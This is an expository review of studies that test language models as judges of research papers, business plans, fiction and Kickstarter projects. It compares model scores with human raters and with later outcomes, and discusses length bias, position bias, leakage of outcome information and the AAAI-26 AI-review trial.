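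Models differ in how harshly they rate papers, as they do with essays. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from earlier conferences. Llama 3.3 70B rated the papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did in both years studied.

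Biomedical papers show a similar contrast between coarse and fine judgements. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models using recommendations from H1 Connect, a website where invited experts pick out noteworthy papers. One task was to distinguish papers recommended by at least three experts from papers recommended by none. The other was to predict whether an expert had rated a recommended paper good, very good or exceptional. The models saw only the abstracts.

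| Model | Recommended or not | Which of three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 50% | about 33% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 68.5% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5, best result with six examples | 71.9% | 40.7% |
| PubMedBERT, trained on the task | 80.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained on the task | 84.0% | 46.3% |

The second task was harder partly because it relied on one expert's rating, which is much noisier than the first task's contrast between papers that several experts admired and papers that none did. The results also call for caution because PubMedBERT, a small, older model that sorts text into categories, did almost as well as GPT-4o mini. After training on thousands of examples, both models may have learned which topics and types of study the website's experts tend to recommend. That would help them predict recommendations without judging how well the research was done.

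These results could arise even if models are no worse at judging excellent papers than other papers. Suppose that a model's scores and the papers' quality follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6. The model would then rank two papers correctly 86% of the time if their quality differed by two standard deviations, but only 60% of the time if it differed by half a standard deviation. Such a model could help find the weakest submissions but be of little use for choosing prizewinners.

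Models and people also criticise different things. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models more often criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people more often criticised the cost of computation. In the study of 12 models, the share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for people. A model and a person can therefore give a paper the same score for different reasons, and an author who fixes everything the model mentioned may still be told by people that the paper is hard to follow.

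### What a shared taste for polish would produce

A model and a panel can also agree because both are wrong in the same way. Suppose the model's scores and the experts' scores each have a correlation of 0.7 with how polished a plan is, and have nothing else in common. The two sets of scores would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is close to the 0.52 that Csaszar and colleagues found. If polish were the only reason for the agreement, a founder could learn nothing about the business from it beyond how well the plan was presented.

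Their companion experiment suggests that investors do respond to presentation. For each of ten business plans, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the founder's description of the problem, and it made up the rest, including the solution, the market and the sales strategy. They corrected the spelling and grammar in the founders' originals, then had 250 people with investment experience score the plans without knowing who had written them. The GPT-3.5 versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average, even though the model had no information about the founders or their progress.

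The model may have had better ideas than some of the founders, since it had an advantage over the five plans that a start-up accelerator had rejected but not over the five it had accepted. The evaluators also scored the accepted founders' plans about 0.55 standard deviations above the rejected ones, so they were probably responding to more than fluent writing. In the comparison with competition judges, the model agreed with investors much less on writing (0.30) than on financials (0.57). This also counts against polish as the whole explanation, although a neat table of projections is a kind of polish too.

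A tester can estimate how much agreement would remain without a surface feature such as length. If *r* is the correlation between the model and the experts, and *m* and *e* are their correlations with length, the correlation with length held constant is

(r − me) / √((1 − m²)(1 − e²)).

When *r* is 0.52, the adjusted correlation falls to 0.36 if *m* and *e* are both 0.5, and to 0.06 if they are both 0.7. This adjustment can remove too much, because founders who understand their business may also write fuller plans. It can also remove too little, because length is only part of what makes a plan look professional. A more direct test would be to have an editor rewrite every plan in the same plain style and at the same length, then have the model and a new panel of investors score the rewritten versions.

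## Agreement with readers and writers on fiction

Checking for errors is little help in judging fiction, because an unreliable narrator can get the facts wrong on purpose and a character can speak ungrammatically for a whole novel. Two tests first released in 2025 measured how well language models judge fiction, and they gave very different results.

### Reddit's favourites and annotators' favourites

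*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to a prompt and readers vote for the stories they like. A judge is right if it picks the story with more votes.

Stories posted early have longer to collect votes, so the team kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

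Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the winner 73% of the time, and GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models did so 70% or 71% of the time. Models that the team trained on 43,827 older pairs reached 78%, so the votes are at least that predictable.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from texts by 20 language models. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (publishable). A pair of texts qualified for the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

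The 14 model judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. Seven reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences, averaged 58.2%.

| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | Reddit users | 20 language models |
| Kinds of writing | short stories in English | 51 kinds in English and Chinese, from fantasy to CVs |
| Test pairs | 2,480 | 1,800 |
| Source of preferences | Reddit votes | 11 trained annotators |
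| Cues removed | length, time of posting | errors, large differences in length |
| Model judges' scores | 58% to 73% | 42% to 69% |

### Why the results differ

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, because both benchmarks tested some of the same models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 41% on the English fiction in WritingPreferenceBench, while o4-mini scored 70% and about 56%.

Removing errors probably explains little of it either. Fein and colleagues read 50 LitBench pairs and found bad grammar and incoherence only occasionally in the losing stories. WritingPreferenceBench also left length partly in place as a cue. Ying and colleagues describe its pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians were closer, at about 960 and 790. A judge that favours longer texts should have scored higher because of this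 difference.

The instructions may matter more. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts and used the most accurate one for each family of models. Three of the six asked which story would get more votes on Reddit. Ying and colleagues instead asked which text was better in creativity, style and emotional effect. Some of the 70% may therefore reflect knowledge of what Reddit users like, which is less useful to someone writing a literary novel than to someone posting on Reddit.

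Another likely cause is that models are worse at choosing between machine-written stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their trained model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Readers preferred its "best" story only 56% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories, according to an earlier version of *LitBench* (2025). The trained model scored between 47% and 54% on four outside collections, most of them largely machine-written. It scored 67% on a fifth, which paired people's imitations of famous authors with machines' imitations.

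This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in WritingPreferenceBench averaged 53% on English fiction but 66% on Chinese fiction, and models wrote both.

Judges' scores also varied widely around the overall average of 53.9%, which Ying and colleagues call statistically indistinguishable from chance. On the 1,200 English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%, while a judge that guessed would rarely score more than three points from 50%. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the Chinese pairs, so it tended to choose the texts they had rejected.

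Other findings from WritingPreferenceBench are weaker than they look. Ying and colleagues stress that a single model's accuracy could swing from 18% to 82% between kinds of writing. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all scores are multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs. A judge guessing at random would score that low or that high about one time in 15. The paper also reports identical English scores for two reward models in seven of the eight kinds of writing, which looks like a copying error.

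Ying and colleagues conclude that judging style requires a model to reason in writing before it answers. Their best reward model did this and scored 81.8% in English, but two others that reasoned first scored between 50% and 63%. In LitBench, training a model to reason first lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%. On the writing tasks in *RMGAP* (2026), the best reward model that output a score directly got 67.7% and one that generated its verdict as text got 62.4%, the opposite of Ying and colleagues' ranking.

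### Newer judges and the order of the stories

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested a later set of judges on 263 of the WritingPreferenceBench pairs. The sample covers all eight kinds of writing, not only fiction. The judges averaged 57.8%, and giving them a rubric made almost no difference. The rise from 53.9% is weak evidence of progress because the judges were different and there were far fewer pairs. Newer models have since overtaken all of these judges too.

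Each judge saw every pair twice, with the texts in both orders. If a judge changes its choice when the texts swap places, it is right once and wrong once, so that pair contributes exactly 50% to its accuracy. Let A be its overall accuracy and c the share of pairs on which it changes its choice. Its accuracy on the other pairs is then

a = (A − c/2) / (1 − c),

provided it never declares a tie or fails to answer. The last column below applies this formula to the results without a rubric.

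| Judge | Accuracy | Choice changed with the order | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

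DeepSeek looks mediocre overall, but it agreed with the annotators about 72% of the time when it chose the same text in both orders. That figure is based on about 100 pairs, so it could be off by nine points either way. A writer comparing two drafts can submit them in both orders and ignore the answer if the winner changes. This wouldn't help much with Kimi, which was the most consistent judge but agreed with the annotators only slightly more often than chance.

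Models do much better when they only have to describe a story, which is much easier than judging how good it is. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people and a model labelled 100 stories for traits such as genre, tone and whether the story followed its prompt. The model agreed with the people 89.9% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 91.6% of the time. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends developing measures of individual features of a narrative instead of one general benchmark of quality.

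### What professional writers notice

In an early study of creativity, published in 2024, literary experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36. When language models of that period applied the same tests, the correlation between their verdicts and the experts' was about zero. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, but their disagreement was too small to explain such a low correlation.

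More recent models partly agree with experts. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers closely read short passages of fiction and marked phrases that were original or didn't fit their context. GPT-5 then looked for the same phrases. Its F1 score, which rewards finding the marked phrases and penalises false alarms, was 41 out of 100 for original phrases, compared with about 10 for phrases picked at random. For phrases that didn't fit, it scored 13.5, compared with about 2. A perfect score would require matching every writer's personal taste, so 100 isn't a realistic target.

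Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5's findings predicted which of two passages other expert writers would prefer. A passage whose rate of original phrases was one standard deviation higher had 1.88 times the odds of being preferred. The rate of ill-fitting phrases did not predict the experts' choices. So a literary writer may learn something from the phrases GPT-5 marks as original, but much less from those it marks as ill-fitting. Even the originality findings may add little to a cruder measure, how rarely a passage's wording appears online, which multiplied the odds by 1.66.

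### Lay readers and literary experts

Experts and ordinary readers often reach opposite verdicts on machine-written fiction. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) reanalysed five collections of stories with ratings from 101 readers. The table shows how often readers favoured the machine-written text in four of the collections.

| Readers | Human writers | Machine | Favoured the machine |
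|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | average writers | a small language model | 58% |
| Literature students | writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| Literary critics | the novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Critics and professional writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2% |

For each reader, the team trained a simple model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, using 17 measurable features such as sentence length and variety of topics. They then grouped readers by which features mattered most to the predictions, without using the readers' backgrounds. Most lay readers fell into one of two groups, where sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered most. Most experts fell into the other, where the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of mood mattered more.

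The pattern suggests that the disagreement is more than noise, but the comparison has a serious weakness because the experts and the lay readers read different stories. The critics compared machines with celebrated authors, while the business students compared a machine with average writers. Some of the apparent difference in taste could therefore come from the difference in the stories.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) avoided this problem by giving both kinds of reader the same task. Three AI models, now superseded, and writers from leading American postgraduate programmes wrote excerpts in the style of famous authors. 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each group judged the machine's excerpt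 better written. The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Machine's excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a model given only instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| From a model also trained on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

In the first row, an evaluator that always chose the machine's excerpt would agree with general readers 57% of the time and with trained writers 27% of the time. If it were tested only against general readers, it could pass as slightly informative, even though it would usually disagree with trained writers. A score for a story therefore needs a named audience. Someone writing for a literary magazine should check an evaluator against editors or trained writers, and someone publishing on a popular website against that site's readers.

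Individual general readers are also hard to predict. Their kappa with one another on quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, so two general readers pick the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. A judge that matched a general reader that often would do as well as another reader. LitBench avoids much of this noise by adding up many people's votes.

An average can still be a poor guide to any one person's preferences. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who had voted on which of two chatbots gave the better reply. Rankings of the chatbots based on each person's votes had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, although another method of calculating the individual rankings gave 0.43. Personalised judges, like those that predict individual experts' views of product ideas, might suit a writer with a particular editor in mind.

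### A taste for machine-like prose

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and a language model's ratings of stories on 11 aspects of creativity, with authorship hidden. People rated the human and machine stories about equally on nine aspects and preferred the machine's on two, authenticity and elaboration. The model's ratings of the two groups differed on all 11 aspects and strongly favoured the machine's stories. On some aspects, it gave every machine-written story the same score, so those scores couldn't be used to choose between them.

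Not every judge shows this preference. Without authorship labels, the models in Haverals and Martin's experiment chose GPT-4's passages about half the time, slightly less often than people did. The training that turns a model into an assistant may also have little to do with the preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that this training made models' own stories more predictable but barely increased their preference for predictable stories when judging.

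Many people like machine-written prose, as the general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment did. A model judge with the same preference could represent those readers better than a literary critic would, but only if its preference is about as strong as theirs. In the comparison on 11 aspects of creativity, the model's preference for machine-written stories was much stronger than people's.

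Trained writers seem to dislike machine prose partly because of its stylistic habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through software that detects AI writing. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained writers were less likely to choose excerpts that the software rated as more machine-like. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for about 16% of that effect. After the models were trained on an author's complete works, the software flagged 3% of machine excerpts, down from 97%, and the trained writers slightly preferred the machine excerpts to the human ones.

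A writer who asks a model to polish a story and then asks a model to score it may get a higher score because the prose now has more of the features that trained readers dislike. Before trusting the higher score, the writer could show both drafts, unlabelled and in random order, to a few people from the intended audience.

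## Prediction of what happened later

Experts can all misjudge a plan in the same way, and an evaluator that agrees with them will then be wrong too. Comparing the evaluator's judgements with later outcomes avoids this problem, because a company's sales don't depend on anyone's taste in business plans. But outcomes also depend on luck and competitors, so even a perfect judge of plans would predict them imperfectly. Leakage is also a risk, since a model may already know how an old company turned out.

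### Thirty live crowdfunding projects

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* asked models to predict the outcome of events that were still under way. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money in the autumn of 2025 on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that don't exist yet. Each project had a goal of at least $10,000. All of them had launched after the training data of every tested model ended, so no model could have memorised how much they raised.

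OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised each campaign page in about 500 words, leaving out names and the money raised so far. The researchers collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November and put them in a public archive before they knew the results. Three campaigns closed during that period, so most of their pledges had probably already come in, but the summaries did not show this.

There were three groups of forecasters:

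- **Language models.** Each of 19 models compared every project with every other in both orders, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The model wrote about 300 words of analysis and then named the project that would raise more. Projects were ranked by their wins.
- **Managers.** The 346 managers made three comparisons each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking.
- **Investors.** Three people with MBA training and experience in investment or related work each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

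| Forecaster | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper elsewhere gives the best human's share of correct pairs as about 60%, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

The conditions weren't quite equal. Each investor ranked the projects once, while each model's ranking drew on 58 verdicts per project, which would have evened out some of its mistakes. Each manager saw only six projects, so the managers' figure doesn't show how well any one of them would have ranked all 30.

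The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came near the bottom of the 19 despite strong results on general benchmarks, so a user couldn't have chosen the best forecaster by reputation. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones.

### What 30 projects can settle

With only 30 projects, Gemini's true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87, and the best investor's from about 0.1 to 0.7. A direct test of the difference between the two gave a p-value of 0.063, which meets the 10% standard the researchers had adopted but not the more usual 5%. Gemini's lead over the managers was much clearer, with a p-value of 0.001.

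Gemini's 0.74 was also the highest of 19 results, so it was probably partly luck. The researchers repeated the test on 26 newer projects, without human participants. Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's to 0.49, while GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting reached 0.69. There is therefore good evidence that some models can predict Kickstarter funding, but the evidence that they beat skilled investors comes from only three investors and one set of projects.

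The researchers also measured how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The managers' picks raised 85% of that amount and the best investor's only 50%, although the investor ranked the projects better overall. This measure depends almost entirely on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, which together raised 69% of all the money. A forecaster with both in its top five would score at least 78%, and one that missed either could score at most 66%.

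### Gadgets and apps

By Kickstarter's subcategories, 13 of the 30 projects on the published list were physical products and 17 were apps, websites or other software. The eight projects that raised the most were all physical. Ranking every physical product above every piece of software, with no other distinction, gives a rank correlation of 0.63 with the funds raised, compared with 0.45 for the best investor and 0.74 for Gemini.

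A rule found by looking at the results will fit them, so the 26 newer projects are a fairer test. On those, the rule's correlation is 0.58, compared with 0.63 for Gemini and 0.49 for GPT-5 Mini. Kickstarter's backers prefer gadgets to apps, and much of the models' success could therefore come from ranking gadgets higher. That preference is useful for prediction, and the investors evidently made less use of it. But it would not help the founder of an app judge whether the app was any good. To find out whether the models can do more than this, researchers would need to compare projects separately within gadgets and within apps.

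Funds raised also measure appeal more directly than quality. An expensive product needs fewer backers than a cheap one to raise the same amount, and a founder with a large following starts with an advantage that the summaries didn't show. A campaign can also raise a lot of money for a product that never works. The models had to predict which project would raise more, not which was better, so the outcome at least measured what they were predicting. Such a prediction is useful to someone planning a crowdfunding campaign, but it is only part of what someone needs to know when deciding whether to start a company.

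### A fund's investments after three years

Tang and Carson used an outcome that takes longer to observe, the later value of companies in which a fund manager had invested. They scored the slides that the companies had originally submitted, using the Belfast firm's scoring system, DealsFlow, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the model.

The firm had made 243 investments since 2015, but the newest had had little time to fail. The year of investment alone therefore identified write-offs with an AUC of 0.72, and an evaluator that only guessed each company's age would have looked skilful. Tang and Carson used only the 142 investments that were at least three years old, where the year predicted write-offs no better than chance (AUC 0.45).

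| Predictor | Rank correlation with later value | AUC for identifying write-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Plain model, with none of the safeguards | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Sector, stage and size of first cheque | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Share of factual categories with outside evidence | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Size of first cheque alone | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The full system's lead over the plain model is small, but the 95% interval for the difference, from 0.035 to 0.105, excludes zero. Most of the gain came from the second call to the model, which looks for contradictions. The test can't show whether looking for contradictions caused that gain, since combining two noisy judgements might have helped as much.

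Tang and Carson also did not test the system directly against the predictor built from sector, stage and first cheque. The system's interval, 0.32 to 0.57, overlaps with the simple predictor's, 0.11 to 0.43. The size of the first cheque is the closest measure in the data of the fund's own confidence in a company, and it predicted almost nothing. That is a weak test of the fund's judgement, because cheque size can depend on other things, such as how much a company wants to raise.

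"Later value" is also partly opinion, because it is the money a company has returned plus the fund manager's current valuation of the remaining stake. Across the whole portfolio, such valuations make up 89% of the total.

In a separate study, two of the firm's analysts assessed 20 new applications. For each application, one worked by hand and the other used DealsFlow. An assessment took an average of 44.7 minutes by hand and 18.9 with DealsFlow, not counting about six minutes in which the software ran unattended. The analysts spent half of those 18.9 minutes checking sources and correcting mistakes.

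That checking was necessary. The cited source fully supported 84% of the 240 claims in the reports, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, and the reports missed nine important issues in total. The analysts worked with the firm and weren't independent of the system's developers. Tang and Carson also didn't compare the conclusions the analysts reached by the two methods, so the study shows that the system saved time but not that it improved decisions.

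### What the model might already have known

The correlation of 0.45 would be more impressive if the evaluator had known only what the fund knew when it invested. Information about what happened next could have reached it in three ways:

- **Web searches.** The system searched the web without any limit on dates, so it could find articles published years after the investment.
- **The company register.** It received each company's current status, which might be "dissolved".
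- **Training data.** The model's knowledge extended to May 2026, after most of the outcomes.

Tang and Carson looked for signs of leakage. The system found outside evidence for 64% of the factual categories it scored among companies that had more than doubled in value, compared with 38% among write-offs. Leakage would produce this pattern, because successful companies attract press coverage and failed ones disappear from the web, but the pattern could also arise if the successful companies were already doing well when they applied. The share of categories with outside evidence had a correlation of only 0.22 with later value, so this share alone doesn't explain the whole result. The articles the system found could still have influenced its scores in other ways.

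It wouldn't take much leakage to matter. Imagine an evaluator with no skill that recognises a fraction *p* of the failed companies, puts them at the bottom and scores everything else at random. Its AUC would be

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 = 0.5 + *p*/2.

To reach the full system's 0.71, it would need to recognise 42% of the failures, or 18 of the 43.

The scores don't suggest that the model knew which companies had failed. If it had, it should have scored them well below companies that had lost value but survived, yet the median scores of the two groups were almost identical, at 65.2 and 65.0. The system mainly separated the most successful companies from the rest. Leakage could still explain that, since the most successful companies would have had the most favourable coverage to find.

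The common remedy of removing names from old cases doesn't work well on its own. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tested it in *VCBench* while building a public collection of 9,000 profiles of start-up founders. They hid the names of 300 successful founders but left in details such as employers and dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, still identified 77% of the founders. After the team also removed or blurred the other identifying details, the model identified 15%.

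Predictions were much better with the less anonymous profiles. Of the founders that GPT-4o predicted would succeed, 46% succeeded when only the names were hidden, compared with 29% in the final version. The fuller profiles also contained more legitimate information, but the team suspects that more of the difference came from GPT-4o recognizing the founders. Predicting live cases and waiting for the results, as in the Kickstarter tournament, is slower but removes this problem.

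### Founders without their plans

VCBench gives the model a founder's education, career, earlier company sales and industry. The model must predict whether the founder's company will be sold or floated for more than $500 million, or raise more than that amount. In the data, 9% of founders succeeded. VCBench provides little evidence about how well models judge plans, because it doesn't contain any.

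GPT-4o's picks succeeded about three times as often as the average founder in the benchmark, but it found only 16% of the successful founders. GPT-5 picked fewer founders, and more than half of them succeeded, but it found only 4% of the successful ones. Chen and colleagues report that several models beat leading venture capital firms, whose picks succeed 2.9 times as often as the average start-up. They also warn against relying on this comparison, because the benchmark's success rate is far higher than the real market's 1.9%. Investors also have to compete for the founders they want and can't choose freely from a list.

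A checklist can predict which founders will succeed about as well as a model's direct judgement. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write simple rules about founders' careers, such as whether a founder had attended a top-50 university and had already sold or floated a company. Ordinary code then applied the rules. On a measure combining the share of picks that succeeded and the share of successes that were picked, the rules scored 25.0% and GPT-4o scored 25.7%. The rules had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to founders whose outcomes were known. Even so, the result suggests that a few facts from a CV contain most of the information GPT-4o was using.

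### The applications nobody funded

The fund had already chosen to invest in all 142 companies in the DealsFlow test, which probably makes the system look worse than it is. Suppose the system's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later value across all applications, and the fund chose mostly high-scoring applications, halving the spread of scores. The correlation among the funded companies would then be only about 0.28. The fund may also have accepted some weak plans because the founders were exceptional in person. Those companies would tend to do better than their plans suggested, which would lower the correlation further.

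Selection may therefore have hidden some of the system's skill, while leakage may have made it look more skilled than it was. The data can't show which effect was larger, or how often the system would have rejected a company that went on to succeed. The second gap is serious because rejecting an application is the only decision the system can make without a person.

### How well human judges predict

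Business-plan competitions sometimes provide the missing evidence about losers, because researchers can follow them as well as the winners. *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019), the largest such study, found that judges' scores in a Nigerian competition were unrelated to survival, employment, sales or profits three years later.

The judges had good conditions for the task. They were business experts who knew the local market, and they had training and a detailed marking scheme. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and a judge typically spent 30 to 45 minutes on each. McKenzie and Sansone followed more than 1,050 winners, whose grants averaged almost $50,000, and more than 1,050 entrants who had won nothing. They analysed the two groups separately so that they wouldn't mistake the effect of the money for good judgement.

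Among the entrants who won nothing, higher scores went with slightly worse results, though the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Among the winners, higher scores went with somewhat more employees. But higher-scoring winners had also received larger grants, and the relationship was no longer clear once the researchers adjusted for grant size. The judges' overall impression of each plan, which they scored separately, did not predict results any better.

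An independent team had re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original judges' on a 100-point scale. This shows that the two groups were about equally strict, but not that they preferred the same plans.

The outcomes were partly predictable. Among the entrants who won nothing, simple models using a few facts about the owner, including age, sex and the result of a short reasoning test, predicted all four outcomes better than the judges did. These models explained at most 13% of the variation in sales, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.36. Machine-learning methods with 566 possible predictors did no better on average. One part of the judges' marking, the mark for the owner's ability to manage, also predicted all four outcomes among the non-winners, but not among the winners.

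Judges did better in a smaller competition for existing small businesses in Ghana, which Fafchamps and Woodruff organised and describe in *Identifying Gazelles* (2016). Panels of three or four judges read a short plan from each of about 140 owners, then listened to a presentation and asked questions. Businesses that the panels scored one standard deviation higher grew about 0.16 standard deviations more over the next two years. A survey of the owners' ability, management practices and access to credit predicted growth slightly better than the panels did. But the judges had noticed something that the survey didn't capture, because adding the panel's score to the survey explained another 1.6 percentage points of the variation in growth.

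The judges in Ghana often disagreed. The typical gap between the most and least favourable judge of a business was 1.2 standard deviations. Judges who scored at random would typically have been 1.6 to 2 apart, so there was some agreement, but not much. The Ghanaian judges may have predicted better than the Nigerian judges because they met the owners, or because the businesses had been running for nine years on average, while most of the Nigerian entrants were proposing new ones.

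These studies set a low standard for a model to beat. They also weaken the case for judging a model by its agreement with investors. GPT-3.5's scores for competition plans agreed fairly well with investors' scores, but if investors can't predict which companies will succeed, a model that agrees with them may not be able to either. A model's predictions should be compared with predictions based on simple facts about the founder and the business, as well as with experts' predictions.

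### From a ranking to one founder's score

The Kickstarter and DealsFlow results suggest that some evaluators can rank a batch of ventures better than chance, which is useful to a fund with 500 applications and time to read 50. Ranking helps less when there is only one application.

A project's rank in the Kickstarter tournament didn't show whether it would reach its funding goal. Eleven of the 30 projects did, but another 30 ranked the same way might have had two successes or 25.

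DealsFlow scores each company individually, but interpreting a score requires the fund's records of how its investments turned out. If the scores in each outcome group follow a bell curve with the average and spread that Tang and Carson report, an investment that scored 80 had about a 14% chance of ending as a write-off, and one that scored 60 had about a 45% chance, compared with 30% for all 142 investments. These differences are useful if leakage didn't produce them, but they apply only to one model with one prompt, and to companies that this fund had already chosen. A founder who gets an 80 from a chatbot has no such records, and so can't tell what chance of success the score corresponds to.

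The results are even weaker evidence about the quality of the advice that comes with a score. Each model in the Kickstarter tournament wrote about 300 words of analysis before each choice, but the researchers scored only the choices. A model can pick the right winner for a bad reason. For example, it might choose a project because it prefers vacuum cleaners to apps, but attribute the choice to the strength of the team. Tang and Carson's analysts checked whether sources supported the claims in the written reports, but not whether a founder who acted on the reports would do better.

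Even an accurate prediction doesn't show what to change. Gadgets raised more than apps, but a founder wouldn't necessarily raise more by turning an app into a gadget. To test a model's advice, researchers would have to randomly choose which founders receive it, then compare how their ventures turned out with those of the founders who didn't.

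## What use in the field shows

To find out whether a model's feedback helps, researchers have to give it to people and observe the effects. People may like the feedback but not act on it, or act on it without improving their work. A founder could enjoy a perceptive comment and then ignore it, or follow bad advice and lose money. Satisfaction is easier to measure than improvement, so the largest studies mostly report whether people liked the feedback or changed their work.

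### An AI review for every paper

AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them all in less than a day, for under $1 each. The system worked through each paper in steps:

1. Look for problems with the paper's main argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance, one at a time. The model could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
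2. Combine the findings into a draft review.
3. Check the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and mistakes.
4. Write the final review.

A second model flagged reviews with possible problems, such as offensive language, and the team read the flagged ones. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Each had a clear label and appeared beside at least two human reviews, without replacing any.

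Authors and committee members could then rate both kinds of review on a scale from −2 to 2. The conference received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. AI reviews were rated higher on six of the nine criteria. The table shows the gap in average ratings for eight of the nine.

| Criterion | Gap | Better rated |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 | AI |
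| Suggesting better presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| Suggesting better research design | 0.49 | AI |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 | AI |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 | human |
| Not making technical errors | 0.22 | human |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | human |

These gaps are hard to interpret because the mix of raters differed between the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors gave every review a 0 and committee members gave every review a 1, AI reviews would average 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, and found that authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The mix of raters therefore doesn't fully explain the preference, but it may make the gaps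 in the table too large or too small.

In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. They also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and a shallow grasp of the field. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

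### What "useful" means in a survey

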